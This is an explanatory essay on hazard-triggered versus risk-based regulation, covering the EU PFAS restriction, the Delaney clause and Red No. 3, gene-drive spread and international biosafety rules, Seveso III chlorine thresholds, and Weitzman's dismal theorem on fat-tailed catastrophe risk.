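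The cost-benefit committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. According to *Universal PFAS Restriction*, by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific, this ended almost five and a half years of formal evaluation. The Commission still has to propose the restriction before it can become law, and Boursorama's French news report *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the legislation. Meanwhile, Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026) reported in December that the EU had added one group of PFAS, the long-chain PFCAs, to its list of persistent organic pollutants.

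### The Delaney clause and Red No. 3

The purest hazard-based rule in chemical law is American and long predates the European ones. In 1958, Congress required companies to prove that new food additives were safe. The Delaney Clause, named after New York congressman James Delaney, added that no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause does not mention dose, potency, exposure or benefits. In 1960, Congress applied the same rule to colourings.

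Its supporters had a scientific reason for this. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, told Congress in 1960 that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. His department did not want the discretion to set one, because it would have had no basis for choosing a number.

By the 1980s, toxicologists had methods for estimating such risks, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on them to approve two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals. It estimated that one of them, Orange No. 17, posed a lifetime cancer risk to a user of at most one in 19 billion. At that risk, if all 240 million Americans had used the dye throughout their lives, the expected number of extra cancers would have been about 0.013. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risk was trivial but struck down the approvals because Congress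 had left no exception for trivial risks.

Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, also lost its approval in January 2025. Two studies had found tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of it. The FDA explained that the dye causes these tumours through a hormonal process specific to rats, that people typically consume far less than the rats did, and that studies in other animals and in humans had not found the effect. It said the available science did not support claims that the dye puts people at risk, but the Delaney clause still required it to withdraw the approval. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug makers have another year.

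Even this rule, the strictest in chemical law, depended on the FDA to apply it. The FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat tumours, but left it in food for another 35 years, until campaigners petitioned for its removal. If the dye had been dangerous, the rule would not have protected the people who ate it in those years.

Congress has twice made exceptions to the clause when its consequences were unpopular or impractical. In 1977, it blocked a ban on the sweetener saccharin, and in 1996 it exempted pesticide residues, which must now meet a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The European Union, which has a reputation for hazard-based regulation, allows Red No. 3 in cocktail cherries, based on an acceptable daily intake.

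### The reasons, and which concern unlimited harm

Flemming's reason was that nobody could calculate a safe dose. Supporters of the newer rules put more weight on the difficulty of predicting exposure, as with paraquat and PFAS. De Sadeleer notes that effects may also stay hidden for decades. PAN UK, a campaign group, adds in *Hazard vs. risk-based approaches to protecting health and environment from pesticides* (2021) that controls which rely on people's behaviour, such as wearing protective clothing, have a very high failure rate. These arguments are about probability. They do not depend on the harm being unlimited, because they would apply equally to a chemical that could at worst irritate the skin.

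Irreversibility is relevant to unbounded severity. If a carcinogen breaks down in a few weeks, a regulator who wrongly allowed it can ban it, and new exposure soon ends. If a substance hardly breaks down, exposure continues for generations even after a ban, and nobody can predict how high the level will rise or what effects scientists will discover. The total harm is still finite, because factories will make only a finite amount, but a regulator deciding today cannot estimate it. Red No. 3 does not pose this problem.

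An administrative reason for acting on hazard alone is that risk assessment is slow. De Sadeleer argues that cut-offs are faster and cheaper because experts can skip most of the assessment. That is plausible for a single pesticide, although the years spent on defining hormone disruptors and evaluating PFAS show that acting on hazardous properties can be slow too. Delay matters more for persistent substances because the stock grows while officials deliberate. Ten more years of releasing 100 tonnes a year of the thousand-year chemical would add almost 1,000 tonnes that nobody could recover.

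Many supporters also say that the maker should bear the burden of proof. That burden determines who pays for research and who loses when the research is inconclusive, whether the hazard is mild or severe. European law already puts it on the maker of every pesticide, including those that go through a full risk assessment. The burden of proof cannot justify a cut-off, because a cut-off without exceptions gives the maker no way to meet that burden, however good the evidence.

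### Are cut-offs unscientific?

Opponents often call cut-offs fundamentally unscientific. Solecki, drawing on a 2018 report by the EU's Chief Scientific Advisors, writes that these opponents believe a full risk assessment protects people just as well. They can also point out that medicines regulators do not use cut-offs of this kind.

PAN UK answers that hazard versus risk is a false choice, since European law uses both. It quotes Bjorn Hansen, then head of the European Chemicals Agency, who said that the European system's laboratory tests and hazard classes are international standards. Hansen argued that both approaches are based on risk, because when people are certain to be exposed, harm is likely and a regulator can act on the hazard alone. Some exposure to pesticides is close to certain, since farmers spray them on food and in the open air. But certain exposure to a very small dose does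 not make harm likely, and Hansen's argument does not account for the billionfold differences in potency that Doe and colleagues emphasise.

ChemSec replies that a detailed calculation is no more scientific than a simple rule if its inputs are guesses. For example, it says the law ignores mixtures, even though people take in many chemicals at once and a combination may be more harmful than its parts. This is not entirely true of pesticides, since the 2009 regulation requires assessors to consider known combined effects wherever accepted methods exist. But such methods are often lacking, and an assessment that leaves out an effect for that reason can make a substance look safer than it is.

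Leonelli's point that any level of protection is a value judgement also applies to the choice between regulating chemicals by hazard or by risk. Solecki calls this choice a political decision, and PAN UK says it depends on the level of risk a society will tolerate.

The critics are right about cases like the FDA's decision on a food dye. The Delaney clause made the agency disregard evidence it already had, and the dye leaves the diet as soon as companies stop adding it. A cut-off is easier to defend for a chemical that never breaks down, because it spares regulators from relying on an estimate of long-term harm that nobody can make with confidence.

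## Letting the hazard open an assessment: gene drives and hazardous sites

A regulator can use a cut-off to avoid relying on a doubtful estimate. The middle position between the risk school and the supporters of cut-offs is to use a screening trigger based on a property that inspectors can easily check, and then decide case by case.

Using a hazard to trigger an assessment rather than a ban makes false positives less costly. Suppose a property picks out 100 factories, of which 95 are safe. A cut-off would close those 95, whereas a screening trigger would only make them pay for an assessment. But the trigger protects people from the other five only if the assessors can identify them. This is hard for gene drives because they complicate the exposure estimate in a risk assessment.

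### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random to each offspring. If an animal has only one copy of a new gene, about half of its offspring will normally inherit it, but a gene drive raises that share.

The best-studied type is the homing drive, which contains the instructions for CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. Suppose a mosquito inherits a chromosome with the drive from its father and an ordinary one from its mother. In the cells that make its eggs or sperm, CRISPR-Cas9 cuts the mother's chromosome at the spot where the drive would sit. The cell repairs the cut by copying the matching stretch of the father's chromosome, which includes the drive. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so almost all of the offspring inherit it, and the copying happens again when they make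 their own eggs or sperm.

Population geneticists can describe the spread with a short equation. Let *q* be the drive's frequency, meaning the share of the relevant chromosomes in the population that carry it. Let *c* be the conversion rate, the share of ordinary chromosomes that the drive converts in mosquitoes with one copy. Assume that mosquitoes mate at random and that the drive does not affect their survival or fertility. A share *q*² of the mosquitoes then have two copies and always pass the drive on. Another 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one copy and pass it on with probability (1 + *c*)/2. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

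*q*′ = *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × (1 + *c*)/2 = *q*[1 + *c*(1 − *q*)]

If *c* is zero, the frequency stays the same, as it does for an ordinary gene. If *c* is 0.9, a mosquito with one copy passes the drive to 95% of its offspring, and the frequency almost doubles each generation while the drive is rare. The table starts with a frequency of 1%. Its last column is for a drive that leaves every carrier with 20% fewer offspring.

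| Generation | Ordinary gene | Drive, no cost to carriers | Drive, 20% fewer offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% | 12% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% | 27% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.2% | 56% |
| 14 | 1% | Almost 100% | 99.7% |

In a real population, the ordinary gene's frequency would drift a little above or below 1% by chance. The drive that does not harm its carriers' survival or reproduction would pass 99% in ten generations, which is less than a year if each generation takes a month.

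### What happens to the exposure estimate

Releasing fewer mosquitoes delays a homing drive but does little to prevent it from taking over. If a developer released a hundredth as many, so that the drive started at 0.01%, it would still pass 99%, only eight generations later than with the larger release. With most chemicals, by contrast, halving the amount released roughly halves the exposure.

Even a persistent chemical stops accumulating once factories stop releasing it, but a gene drive can keep spreading without further releases. An assessor therefore needs to know whether fertile carriers will reach one population after another, perhaps moved by wind or a lorry. Because mosquitoes cross borders, a government that approves a release of mosquitoes carrying a drive may in effect be deciding for its neighbours as well.

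The equation describes a single population that mixes freely. Deserts, dry seasons and long distances would slow or stop a real drive. Spread also doesn't imply harm, since a drive that changed only eye colour might reach every mosquito of its species and injure nobody. A regulator can still ask what the genetic change does and how other species would respond to it, but can't count on limiting the damage by keeping the release small.

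### Costs, resistance and local drives

Natural selection removes most harmful genes. An ordinary gene that left its carriers with 20% fewer offspring would fall from 1% to about 0.1% in ten generations. A drive with the same cost keeps spreading, as the last column of the table shows. While it is rare, its frequency changes each generation by a factor of about

(1 + *c*)(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share of offspring that carriers lose. With *c* at 0.9, the drive spreads from a low frequency as long as *s* is below about 47%.

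Developers can therefore design a drive to spread a gene that damages the population. Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London tested one in 2018 on caged *Anopheles gambiae*, one of Africa's main malaria mosquitoes. Their drive disrupts the gene *doublesex*, and females with two disrupted copies are sterile. It reached every mosquito in the cages within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations died out.

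A drive may also fail because of resistance. Sometimes a cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends instead of copying the drive. This can change the DNA there so that the enzyme can no longer cut it. If the altered gene still works, its carriers are immune to the drive, and if the drive reduces survival or fertility, they will have more offspring than the mosquitoes that carry it. Their descendants may then replace those mosquitoes. To make resistance less likely, the Imperial team chose a part of *doublesex* that hardly varies in nature, because most changes there stop the gene from working. Resistance may limit a drive's harm, but a regulator who relied on it would be assuming that the drive will not work as designed.

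Some gene drives are designed to stay local. In a split drive, the gene for the cutting enzyme is separate from the rest of the drive in the genome and does not copy itself. Carriers pass it to half of their offspring, like any other gene, so it becomes rarer as they mate with wild mosquitoes, and the drive stops spreading. Threshold drives spread only when carriers exceed a certain share of the population. If that share is 30%, a release that brings carriers to 60% on an island could spread the drive through the island's population, while a few carriers migrating to the mainland would not establish it there.

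For these designs, the number of mosquitoes released matters again, and an ordinary exposure estimate becomes more useful. "Gene drive" is a broad category, like "carcinogen". An assessment lets regulators distinguish a split drive from one that could spread across a continent, while a ban on all gene drives would treat them the same.

### The international rules

The main international rules come from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, and from its Cartagena Protocol. The protocol covers the safe handling, transport and use of living modified organisms. Governments adopted it in January 2000, and it came into force in September 2003, according to Global Issues' *Biodiversity Meet Suggests New Guidelines on Synthetic Biology Amid Persisting Questions* (2024).

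The protocol applies when someone has used modern biotechnology to give a living organism a new combination of genetic material, which is easy to check. A glowing ornamental fish and a mosquito with a gene drive both meet this test. Annex III then requires a case-by-case risk assessment. Its steps resemble those for a chemical, and it ends with a recommendation on whether the overall risk is acceptable or manageable.

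Under the annex, assessors are to consider the exposure of the "likely potential receiving environment". That environment might be the fields around a farm for a genetically modified maize plant, but for a homing drive it might be everywhere the target species lives.

If scientific uncertainty leaves the assessment inconclusive, the protocol allows a government to refuse the import but does not require it to. Under Annex III, a lack of scientific knowledge does not in itself indicate a particular level of risk or the absence of risk.

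Governments first extended their general statements on synthetic biology to gene drives in 2016. That year's Convention on Biological Diversity decision, *Synthetic biology*, notes that earlier precautionary wording "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing gene drives". At the next conference, in Egypt in 2018, a draft called for a precautionary approach to gene drives specifically. Delegates were still struggling to agree on the whole text the day after it came out (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018).

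Governments eventually adopted decision 14/19, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, which is still the most important international statement on releasing gene drives. It recognises that synthetic biology has both potential benefits and potential adverse effects, and it commits governments to regular horizon scanning for new developments. On gene drives, it calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider a release, even an experimental one, only after scientifically sound, case-by-case risk assessments and with measures in place to avoid or minimise harm. Where appropriate, governments should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect.

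Decision 14/19 calls for scrutiny before a release but does not prohibit a release that passes, so it is not a moratorium, although it is sometimes taken for one. It leaves each government to judge whether an assessment is good enough, even though the mosquitoes may spread beyond its territory.

### Guidance in 2024 and decisions in 2026

The next dispute was over how to carry out the assessments. In October 2024, the members of the Cartagena Protocol adopted decision CP-11/7 in Cali, Colombia. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), they welcomed "additional voluntary guidance materials" for assessing gene-drive organisms case by case, and invited governments and others to use them and report on how useful they were. The decision also calls for governments to consider related issues, including the traditional knowledge of indigenous peoples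 and local communities, when making decisions.

The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research, described the Cali agreements as a "turning point" in its *Outcome Statement* (2024). Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the research, had called before the meeting for an independent review of the guidance. That request was reasonable because the guidance will shape later decisions. But the guidance is voluntary and sets out how assessors should study a drive, so it does not authorise or forbid a release.

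Progress then slowed when a small minority of countries blocked work on further guidance at a meeting in Panama in October 2025, according to *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025), a report for Third World Network. The resulting draft from the scientific advisory body of the Convention on Biological Diversity still had competing options in square brackets. One would set up a new expert group on risk assessment and another would expand training based on existing guidance, but both assumed that assessments would continue.

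A separate draft on synthetic biology was no closer to agreement. According to Third World Network, an expert group had by then examined several technologies, including gene drives against disease-carrying and invasive species. In August 2026, after talks in Nairobi, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) still left open the choice between "adopt" and "take note" in its opening paragraph. Target Malaria, a research project developing gene-drive mosquitoes, says in *CBD SBSTTA-28* that delegates repeatedly defended case-by-case assessment but still disagreed about precaution. Third World Network agreed that major differences remained and criticised what it saw as unverified claims about benefits.

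Governments settled both texts in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists the risk assessment of living modified organisms and synthetic biology among the subjects of nearly 50 decisions. It reports no ban or moratorium on gene drives.

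### Rules for the laboratory

Some national rules apply much earlier, when researchers are still working with caged insects or yeast in a laboratory. These rules are a clearer example of a hazard trigger than the Cartagena Protocol, because they single out gene drives from other genetic modifications.

The Netherlands has required a licence for laboratory work with gene drives since 2016. Before that, some of this work could have gone ahead under the lighter procedures for low-risk organisms. Australia amended its Gene Technology Regulations in 2019 so that work with a functional gene drive no longer counts as a "notifiable low risk dealing" and instead requires a licence from the national regulator.

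In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, revised its guidelines on genetic research in 2024. The guidelines now require at least biosafety level 2 containment, the second lowest of four levels, for organisms with gene drives, and a laboratory's biosafety committee must approve the experiments before they begin. The guidelines bind institutions that receive NIH money for this kind of research, so a private company without such funding can fall outside them.

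In all three countries, the presence of a gene drive therefore triggers an assessment, even if no one has shown that the drive is likely to escape or would cause harm if it did. None of the three bans the research, and a laboratory with suitable containment can get approval. Requiring an assessment at the laboratory stage makes sense because the drive can still be contained then, and the escape of a few insects could matter as much as a deliberate release.

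### The case for a moratorium

Many environmental groups want the hazard to serve as a cut-off that bars releases, at least for now, rather than only as a trigger for assessment. *Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016), by the International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology, whose members include Friends of the Earth and the ETC Group, described gene drives as a way to "re-engineer or eradicate entire species at a time". In the same year, more than 160 organisations called for a moratorium on releases.

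The argument for one rests largely on how gene drives differ from ordinary products. A company can recall a drug, and a government can ban a pesticide and wait for it to break down, but nobody knows how to recall a drive that has spread through a wild population. Developers have proposed a second drive to overwrite the first, but it would have to reach and convert the same wild insects, and it would leave some engineered DNA behind.

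Gene drives also make it harder to collect evidence in the usual way. Regulators often let developers move from the laboratory to a small field trial and then to wider use, with each step informing the next. But a small trial of a self-sustaining drive could become a full release if a few mosquitoes escaped. Developers can reduce this risk by running the trial on a remote island or by testing a split drive first, though neither would reproduce everything that might happen on a continent.

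The reply is that waiting also leads to deaths. The World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2025* estimated that malaria caused 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. About 95% of the deaths were in its African region, and roughly three quarters of those were of children under five. That is about 435,000 children a year, or one every 73 seconds, which is consistent with a statement by an advocate of the research, quoted in The Ghana Report's *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course*, that malaria kills a child nearly every minute in Africa.

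If a gene drive could prevent a fifth of all malaria deaths, about 122,000 more people would die for each year its use was delayed. Many of them would die even though bed nets, drugs and vaccines already exist. Even if a regulator could later lift a ban on releases, it could not reverse the deaths caused by the delay.

This calculation applies to a drive that works and is ready to use. Until a drive reaches that stage, a moratorium causes deaths only to the extent that it slows development. It could well do so, since developers need field trials and funders may lose interest if no trial is legal. But attributing all malaria deaths to a moratorium overstates its harm, just as expecting every gene drive to cause an extinction overstates the danger of gene drives.

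No developer has announced a release of an engineered gene drive into the wild. SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* (November 2026) described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa". In 2025, researchers in Tanzania had already reported modifying local mosquitoes in the laboratory to hinder malaria parasites taken from infected children. The modification could spread as a drive if the researchers added a source of the cutting enzyme, but they left that out.

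Target Malaria's field releases in Burkina Faso have also used genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. The government halted the project in August 2025, shortly after the latest release. Any government can therefore stop such work on its own territory without an international moratorium, but it cannot by itself stop a release in a neighbouring country.

A general ban has so far failed to win enough support among conservationists too. In 2025, the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and environmental groups, adopted a policy on synthetic biology and rejected a moratorium on genetic engineering, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. The congress's votes do not bind governments.

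The case for a moratorium is strongest for self-sustaining drives that could cross borders and much weaker for a split drive on an island. Case-by-case assessment can distinguish between these cases, but it still leaves the final decision on a border-crossing drive to the country where the developer wants to release it.

### Tonnes of chlorine: the Seveso III Directive

Chemical plants are easier to regulate in this way than gene drives, because chemicals such as chlorine do not reproduce. In 1976, an accident at a factory near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic pollutant, over nearby towns. The European law on major industrial accidents is named after Seveso. Its current version, the Seveso III Directive, dates from 2012 and covers about 12,000 sites.

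Annex I of the directive lists dangerous substances and classes of substance, and gives two threshold quantities for most of them. A site that has at least the smaller quantity is in the lower tier, or in the upper tier if it has at least the larger one.

| Substance | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene, a toxic gas used to make plastics | 0.3 tonnes | 0.75 tonnes |
| Chlorine | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
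| Hydrogen | 5 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Ammonia (anhydrous) | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Petrol and other petroleum products | 2,500 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes |

A company cannot stay outside the law by keeping a little less than the limit of several similar substances. It has to divide the amount of each by its limit and add up the results. For example, a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below the lower limit for both. But both are toxic when inhaled, and

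6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

Because the total is at least 1, the site is in the lower tier.

The operator of a lower-tier site must notify the authorities, write a policy for preventing major accidents and inform the public. An upper-tier operator must also prepare an emergency plan and a safety report. The safety report describes the accidents that could happen, how likely they are or what conditions would lead to them, and how far the damage would reach. It must also show that the operator has taken the necessary measures to prevent them. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years.

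Both quantities reflect how much of a substance could escape, but not how likely an escape is or who would be exposed, so neither measures risk. A plant with 30 tonnes of chlorine in a double-walled tank, far from any town, must write a safety report, while a plant with 24 tonnes in a corroded tank next to a school does not have to, although it poses a much greater risk.

This would be a serious defect in a cut-off, but it matters less in a trigger for a report. The remote plant has to do some paperwork but may keep operating. The plant beside the school still has its lower-tier duties, and an inspector may find the corrosion. The directive requires the authorities to prohibit a site from operating if the operator's safety measures are seriously deficient, but not merely because the site holds chlorine.

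False negatives are the larger problem. If the plant beside the school had 9 tonnes of chlorine and no other listed substance, the directive would not apply to it. A company with 30 tonnes could leave the upper tier by cutting its stock to 24. This makes the site safer if the company needs less chlorine or can make it as required, but if it merely orders smaller deliveries more often, some of the danger moves to the roads, which the directive does not cover. Legislators can cover more dangerous sites by lowering the limits, which is practical as long as the resulting duties are light.

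The limits also reflect potency only roughly. Phosgene has a lower limit than chlorine because it is more toxic, but many substances have no entry of their own and share the limit for their class. The limit for the most acutely toxic class is 5 tonnes. The imaginary toxin that kills an adult with one microgram would fall into that class, so a laboratory could keep almost five trillion lethal doses of it before the directive applied.

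For most industrial chemicals, tonnage is still a good trigger for an assessment. An inspector can check it from delivery records and the size of the tanks, without estimating probabilities. Those estimates come later, in the safety report, where risk analysts may disagree widely about the same plant. Some AI laws similarly use training compute as a trigger.

A tonnage threshold works for chlorine because a leak cannot release more than the site holds, so a small enough stock can cause only a limited accident. No such threshold exists for a self-sustaining gene drive, because a few fertile mosquitoes may be enough to start its spread. The Dutch, Australian and American laboratory rules therefore apply according to the organism's design, regardless of how many organisms the laboratory holds.

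## Does expected value fail when losses have no known limit?

An analyst estimating the expected loss from a chlorine plant knows the upper limit on possible losses. For a self-sustaining gene drive, the analyst may have to choose that limit with little evidence. Expected value remains a useful guide if the choice hardly changes the estimate, but if it changes the estimate a lot, the regulator's decision depends on the analyst's guess.

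### How a cap can decide the answer

Suppose a certain kind of facility has one accident a year, which always kills at least one person. Let *S* be the number of deaths, and let the chance that it exceeds any number *s* be

*P*(*S* > *s*) = *s*⁻ᵃ, for *s* ≥ 1

The exponent *a* determines how fat the tail is. If *a* is 2, one accident in 100 million kills more than 10,000 people, compared with one in 100 if *a* is 0.5.

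The analyst sets a cap, *B*, and counts any larger loss as *B*. The first death is certain, and each further death counts with the probability that the toll gets that far. Adding up these probabilities gives

expected capped loss = 1 + (*B*¹⁻ᵃ − 1)/(1 − *a*)

This is 2 − 1/*B* when *a* is 2, and 2√*B* − 1 when *a* is 0.5. (When *a* is exactly 1, the formula becomes 1 + ln *B*.)

| Cap | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 |
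|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 2.0 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 62 |
| 1 million deaths | 2.0 | 3.0 | 14.8 | 1,999 |
| 1 billion deaths | 2.0 | 3.0 | 21.7 | 63,245 |

When *a* is 2, almost any cap gives about the same expected loss. When *a* is 0.5, raising the cap from a million to a billion makes the expected loss about 32 times as large. Suppose a safety rule would halve the number of accidents at a cost of $100 billion a year, and the government values preventing a death at $10 million. With the lower cap, the rule would prevent an expected 1,000 or so deaths a year, a benefit of $10 billion, so the government should reject it. Using the higher cap raises the benefit to $316 billion a year, and the government should adopt the rule.

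Accident records would not settle the matter. When *a* is 0.5, half of all accidents kill fewer than four people. One in a thousand kills more than a million, and with the higher cap these accidents make up 98% of the expected loss. Yet a century of records would have a 90% chance of containing none of them.

The total keeps rising with the cap only if *a* is 1 or less. The tails in the first two columns are also fat, but their totals level off because the probability of a large loss falls faster than its size grows.

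### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In this example, the tail was very fat by assumption. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that analysts may end up with such a tail even if they start from a thin one, just because they are unsure how widely outcomes vary. He called this result the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

His model has two periods, the present and about two centuries from now. Consumption, meaning what an average person has to live on after climate damage, is 1 today and *C* in the future. Economists often assume that the logarithm of *C* follows a normal distribution, a bell curve with thin tails, and that its standard deviation *s* is known.

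The model's result also depends on how much an extra unit of consumption matters to people who have very little. Under "constant relative risk aversion", the value of an extra unit is *C*⁻ᶯ, where *C* is consumption and η (eta) measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, a common estimate, an extra dollar matters four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth of today's consumption.

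Weitzman asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one more unit of future consumption whatever happens, which is the price of a small amount of insurance. Ignoring economic growth and any preference for the present over the future, this price is the expected value of *C*⁻ᶯ. For a bell curve with η at 2, it equals *e* to the power 2*s*².

| Standard deviation *s* | Price of one guaranteed unit |
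|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2,981 |
| 3 | 66 million |

The price is finite for any known *s*, but it rises extremely fast as *s* increases. If *s* is unknown, the analyst has to average over all its possible values, including the very large ones.

Suppose the analyst starts out unsure of *s* and gives each value a weight proportional to *s*⁻ᵏ, so that larger values are less likely. After *n* observations, averaging bell curves of different widths produces a Student-t distribution. It resembles a bell curve in the middle, but far from the centre its height falls only as a power of the distance, 1/|*y*|ⁿ⁺ᵏ, where *y* is the logarithm of *C*. More data make the tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data it stays thicker than a bell curve's.

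To find the price, the analyst multiplies this probability by the value of an extra unit, which grows exponentially as *y* falls. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product eventually grows too. If *n* + *k* is 10 and η is 2, it is about 0.05 at *y* = −10, about 23,000 at −20 and nearly 200 billion at −30. The sum of all these products is infinite, so people should apparently give up almost anything for a little insurance.

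### The value of a life as a stopping point

Everyone would have died long before consumption fell as far as these values of *y* imply. At *y* = −10, for example, someone who now consumes $56,000 a year would have about $2.50 a year.

Weitzman therefore stopped the sum at a starvation level, *D*, below which people die. He derived *D* from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If a life is worth λ (lambda) times annual consumption and η is 2, then

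*D* = 1/(1 + λ)

Estimates for individuals suggest a λ of about 100, which puts *D* at about 1% of today's consumption. But Weitzman wanted λ to represent the value of civilisation, or even of life on Earth, which might be far higher. A λ of 1,000 would put *D* at about 0.1%.

The price of insurance is now finite, but the formal theorem shows that it rises without limit as λ rises, however much data the analyst has. Weitzman illustrated how much λ matters with a catastrophe that has a 0.5% chance of ending all life. If a catastrophe has probability *q* and η is 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the danger is *q*λ/(1 + *q*λ).

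| λ | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The 83% figure is Weitzman's own. The analyst's choice of λ has the same effect as the choice of cap in the accident example. Weitzman thought the only legitimate way to avoid the problem was to have strong prior knowledge that limits total damage. He described the theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle", but he did not think society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change.

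### Would anyone pay an unlimited price?

The infinite price depends on assuming that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought this unrealistic. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the probability of an impact were a decimal point followed by a million zeros and then a 1. Societies actually accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

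Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the objections to the theorem and judged this one the strongest. Mathematicians have known since 1934 that if a utility function has no bound, some gambles have no finite expected utility. Millner suggests replacing Weitzman's utility function with one in which relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption does. The price of insurance is then finite even with a very fat tail.

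Weitzman (2009) had already replied to this kind of proposal in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, saying that a bound merely replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the analyst puts the bound. Millner's own calculations partly support him. In one example, the price changes by a factor of about 100 million as a parameter of the new function goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes above 1. Someone with good reason to choose a value above 1 therefore avoids Weitzman's problem, but Millner acknowledges that the choice is an ethical and empirical question about how bad a catastrophe is.

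The economist Robert Pindyck put a ceiling on the value of an extra unit of consumption. Millner reports that, depending on the level of this ceiling, a fat-tailed distribution could be preferable to a thin-tailed one. A fat tail therefore doesn't always justify more insurance.

Millner also argues that with any bound, however large, events with small enough probabilities cannot change which policy is best. This is correct, but the larger the bound, the smaller the probability must be before an analyst can ignore it. With λ at 1,000, a risk of one in 100,000 is still worth about 1% of all consumption. Regulators often deal with probabilities of that size.

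The objection therefore rules out the infinite price but does not settle how large the finite price should be. Surveys of what people would pay may not answer this. Millner shows that the total value society places on avoiding catastrophe can be infinite even when each individual's value is finite, if a few people are extremely averse to risk.

### Does ignorance have to produce a fat tail?

Other critics dispute the probabilities. Weitzman's starting weights, *s*⁻ᵏ, express ignorance by treating all units of measurement alike. Millner points out that maximum entropy, another standard method, gives weights that fall exponentially, and he counts the resulting distribution as thin-tailed. For the bell curve, however, the average is still infinite with these weights, because the price grows as *e* to the power 2*s*², while the weights fall only as *e*⁻ˢ.

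A firm upper limit on *s* makes the price finite, but the price depends heavily on that limit, which has to come from evidence. In the earlier table, the price is at most about 3,000 if *s* cannot exceed 2, but it may reach 66 million if *s* can be as high as 3.

Weitzman combined 22 studies and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from warming soils and oceans. He estimated about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but called these figures "wildly uncertain". Nordhaus criticised how Weitzman had combined the studies, and used ice cores covering 400,000 years to argue that the warming could not exceed about 12°C.

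As Weitzman noted in his original article, a limit on warming does not by itself limit the damage, because no one has seen what 12°C of warming would do to a modern society. Millner adds that standard climate models in economics assume consumption stays above zero at any finite temperature, even one at which human blood boils. If consumption can reach zero at a possible temperature, Weitzman's problem returns even without a fat tail in temperature.

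Nordhaus also looked for the tail in economic history, using data on falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Suppose the chance that output drops to a fraction *c* of its previous level, or lower, is proportional to *c*ᵃ. The expected value of an extra unit is then finite if *a* is greater than η. Nordhaus estimated *a* at about 4.2 for declines of more than 15% and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply.

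That is useful evidence about ordinary disasters such as wars and collapses in commodity prices. For the worst declines, though, the estimate of 2.4 has a standard error of at least 0.75, so it is not clearly above an η of 2. Nordhaus's formula gives a larger margin because it adds one to the exponent, but that is correct only for the exponent of a probability density. A country in crisis can also trade with its neighbours and get aid from them, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed at once.

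### An infinite price can lead to a small purchase

Even if the first unit of insurance is infinitely valuable, it may not be worth buying very much. Suppose someone has one unit of food this year and expects one unit next year, but has a one-in-10,000 chance of having none next year. If η is 2, the expected value of the first grain of stored food is infinite, because without it the person might have nothing. But the value of storing more falls quickly after that, so the best plan is to save only about 3% of this year's food.

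Several economists made this argument soon after Weitzman's article appeared. Nordhaus added that the theorem does not include a policy choice. It gives a price for guaranteed future consumption but does not compare one level of carbon emissions with another.

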